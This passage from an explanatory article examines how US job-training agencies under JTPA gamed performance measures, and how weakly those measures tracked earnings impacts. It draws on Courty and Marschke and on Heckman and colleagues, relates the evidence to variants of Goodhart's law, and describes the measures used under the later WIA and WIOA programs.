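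Courty and Marschke acknowledge that they can't rule out other explanations for the reforms, such as a new political agenda at the Department, lobbying or chance events in the bureaucracy. They say they found no evidence for these in the changes they examined. But they also write, in a note in the same paper, that companies selling classroom training had lobbied against the cost measure. Those companies had a lot to gain, since agencies bought more classroom training after the measure was dropped.

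The evidence for the cycle is strongest for the 90-day rule, because the Department explained in its guidance that it wanted to stop agencies from keeping unsuccessful trainees enrolled. The evidence is weaker for the follow-up measures, because the complaint that helped bring them about concerned quick job placement, and there is no sign that the Department knew how agencies were using the 90 days.

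Courty and Marschke are fairly optimistic about this process and suggest that performance measures "may need time to work". Barnow, drawing on the same history, is more cautious and advises against large rewards or penalties wherever agencies can manipulate their scores.

### Testing whether rewards weaken a measure

Goodhart's law concerns a change over time. The 2004 article on timing shows that agencies manipulated a rewarded proxy, but it does not show that the proxy tracked earnings impacts better before the rewards began.

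In their 2004 working paper, *A General Test of Gaming*, Courty and Marschke propose measuring the correlation between a performance measure and the organization's true goal before and after the measure takes effect. A fall in the correlation is evidence of gaming. They published the final version of the paper in 2008.

A simplified example shows why the correlation might fall. Let V be the value of an agency's training and let G be the number of points it adds to its score by gaming. Before the reward, the score is V. Afterwards it is V + G. If gaming is unrelated to the quality of training, the correlation between the new score and V is

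σV / √(σV² + σG²),

where σV and σG are the standard deviations of V and G across agencies. If agencies differ as much in their gaming as in the value of their training, the correlation drops from 1 to about 0.71. It drops further if the agencies with the worst training game the most.

The book by Heckman and colleagues reports that Courty and Marschke's model predicts that the correlation will fall after any dysfunctional response. In the simplified version, however, if every agency adds exactly 11.3 points, σG is zero and the correlation doesn't change, so a comparison across agencies would miss this uniform inflation.

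Courty and Marschke applied the test to the introduction of JTPA's follow-up measures. The book describes the result as "some evidence consistent with the hypothesis" and doesn't estimate how far the correlation fell. This is the most direct evidence from JTPA for Goodhart's law, but it doesn't concern the employment rate at termination, which is the main measure in the article on timing. The Department also dropped the cost measure in the same reform. Agencies then changed the training they offered, which could have altered the correlation even if nobody had gamed the follow-up measures.

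### How well the measures tracked earnings impacts

The correlation may have been weak to begin with. *Do Short-Run Performance Measures Predict Long-Run Impacts?* (Heckman, Heinrich and Smith, 2011) used the National JTPA Study to compare the program's measures with its effects on earnings and employment.

An experiment gives the average impact for a group but not for any one person, so the researchers sorted participants into 43 overlapping groups by traits such as race, schooling, welfare receipt and local agency. They used the random assignment to estimate each group's impact, adjusting for people who never enrolled, and then checked whether groups with better performance scores had larger impacts.

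The table converts their results for the two employment measures into the change in earnings impact associated with a 10-point higher employment rate. The percentages in parentheses show how much of the variation in impacts each measure explained.

| Measure | Participants | Earnings impact over 18 months | Earnings impact over 30 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Job at termination | Women | −$12 (0.0%) | −$207 (0.7%) |
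| Job at termination | Men | +$254 (7.8%) | +$367 (1.0%) |
| Job three months later | Women | +$151 (2.5%) | −$187 (0.2%) |
| Job three months later | Men | +$258 (2.6%) | +$1,872 (8.1%) |

These estimates are imprecise. Even the largest, $1,872, has a standard error of $984. The full analysis also covers two pay measures and the impacts on employment, for 32 comparisons in all. No measure explained more than 12.5 percent of the variation in any comparison.

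The relationship was negative in 20 of the 32 comparisons, and Heckman and colleagues conclude that some measures may have rewarded agencies for moving away from the program's goals. The evidence for this is weaker than for their finding that the measures predicted little, because only one of the 32 results is statistically significant at the 5 percent level, and chance alone would produce one or two.

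Courty and Marschke also write that the measures taken three months after termination nearly always explained less than those taken at termination. But in their table, this is true of only 10 of 16 pairs, and of only half the pairs for employment. So these data don't show that the follow-up measure of employment was better or worse than the one it replaced.

The relationship is weak partly because good training can lower earnings at first. Heckman and colleagues pointed out in 2002 that a person who does well in a course may go on to more schooling, and so work less for a while but earn more later.

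The experiment took place when the rewards were already in force, so its data can't show whether the measures had predicted earnings impacts better before then. An older study suggests that they hadn't. Gay and Borus, whose work Heckman and colleagues summarize, studied people who entered four federal programs between December 1968 and June 1970, years before such programs had their first performance measures, which Barnow dates to the late 1970s. Even then, having a job in the quarter after the program had no consistent relationship with earnings impacts. Gay and Borus had no randomly assigned control group and studied different programs, but their result makes it hard to blame the weakness of JTPA's measures mainly on the rewards.

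Short-term measures don't always fail. In a program that trained welfare recipients as home health aides, Zornitsky and colleagues found that people's employment and earnings after training tracked the program's impacts on earnings. The participants were fairly similar and received much the same training. JTPA agencies gave different services to very different people, so a trainee's employment afterwards depended more on who they were and which service they received.

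A weak correlation also doesn't prove the awards were useless. If the awards had made staff work harder and raised every participant's earnings by $100, comparing groups would not have shown the gain, because groups with high and low scores would have gained equally. Heckman and colleagues acknowledge this and say they know of only one study of the question in a program of this type. In that study, incentives in the United Kingdom raised productivity in small teams but not in large ones.

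### JTPA and the variants of Goodhart's law

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguish four ways that a proxy and a goal can come apart. Courty and Marschke use other categories, so matching the four to JTPA is a matter of interpretation:

- **Regressional:** A score reflects luck as well as quality, so the highest scorers are usually luckier than average. New Jersey, which ranked its agencies against each other, probably gave some awards for luck.
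- **Extremal:** A proxy that tracks the goal over its usual range may stop doing so at extreme values. The JTPA studies offer little evidence about this.
- **Causal:** Raising the proxy doesn't help if the action has no effect on the goal. Holding a case open until a trainee finds work raises the employment rate, but doesn't improve the trainee's skills.
- **Adversarial:** People with aims of their own exploit the proxy. The agencies wanted awards and chose closing dates that helped them to win.

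The adversarial variant of Goodhart's law fits the evidence on timing best, because agencies' year-end closings depended on how far they were from their standards. Luck can put the wrong agency at the top of a ranking, but it doesn't explain this pattern.

The measures are only weakly related to training's effect on earnings. This problem is separate from gaming, because an employment rate can be a poor guide to the value of training even when every agency reports it honestly.

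### Measures under the successor programs

The Workforce Investment Act (WIA) replaced JTPA in 2000. Its main employment measure eventually counted only people who had no job when they entered, so an agency could no longer get credit for enrolling someone who kept the same job throughout. WIA also followed people for six months instead of three, which made the starting date matter less.

Agencies could still choose whom to count. Barnow cites a 2002 internal Labor Department review that found agencies in several states were registering people at only half the rate they had under JTPA. The review attributed some of the drop to start-up problems, but it also found that agencies were reluctant to register people who might hurt their results. The General Accounting Office heard the same concern in all the states it visited.

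The current program operates under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act of 2014. For program years 2024 and 2025, the second of which ended in June 2026, the measures listed by the U.S. Department of Labor (2024) include employment rates in the second and fourth quarters after a person leaves the program, median earnings in the second quarter after exit, credentials and gains in skills. The Department uses statistical models to adjust its expectations for each state's economy and participants, which should reduce the advantage of enrolling people who would find jobs easily. It has had to revise these models too, because earlier versions regularly underpredicted participants' earnings, partly by ignoring rising wages.

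Exit dates are now much harder to exploit. Federal regulations issued in 2016 define the exit date as the last day a person received a service. The agency must wait until 90 days have passed without another service before recording that date. Under JTPA, the agency could choose any day within that 90-day period as the exit date.

An agency can still delay an exit by providing another service, which may move the measurement into a later quarter. But the first quarter that counts begins at least three months after the exit, so the agency has to guess whether the person will be working then.
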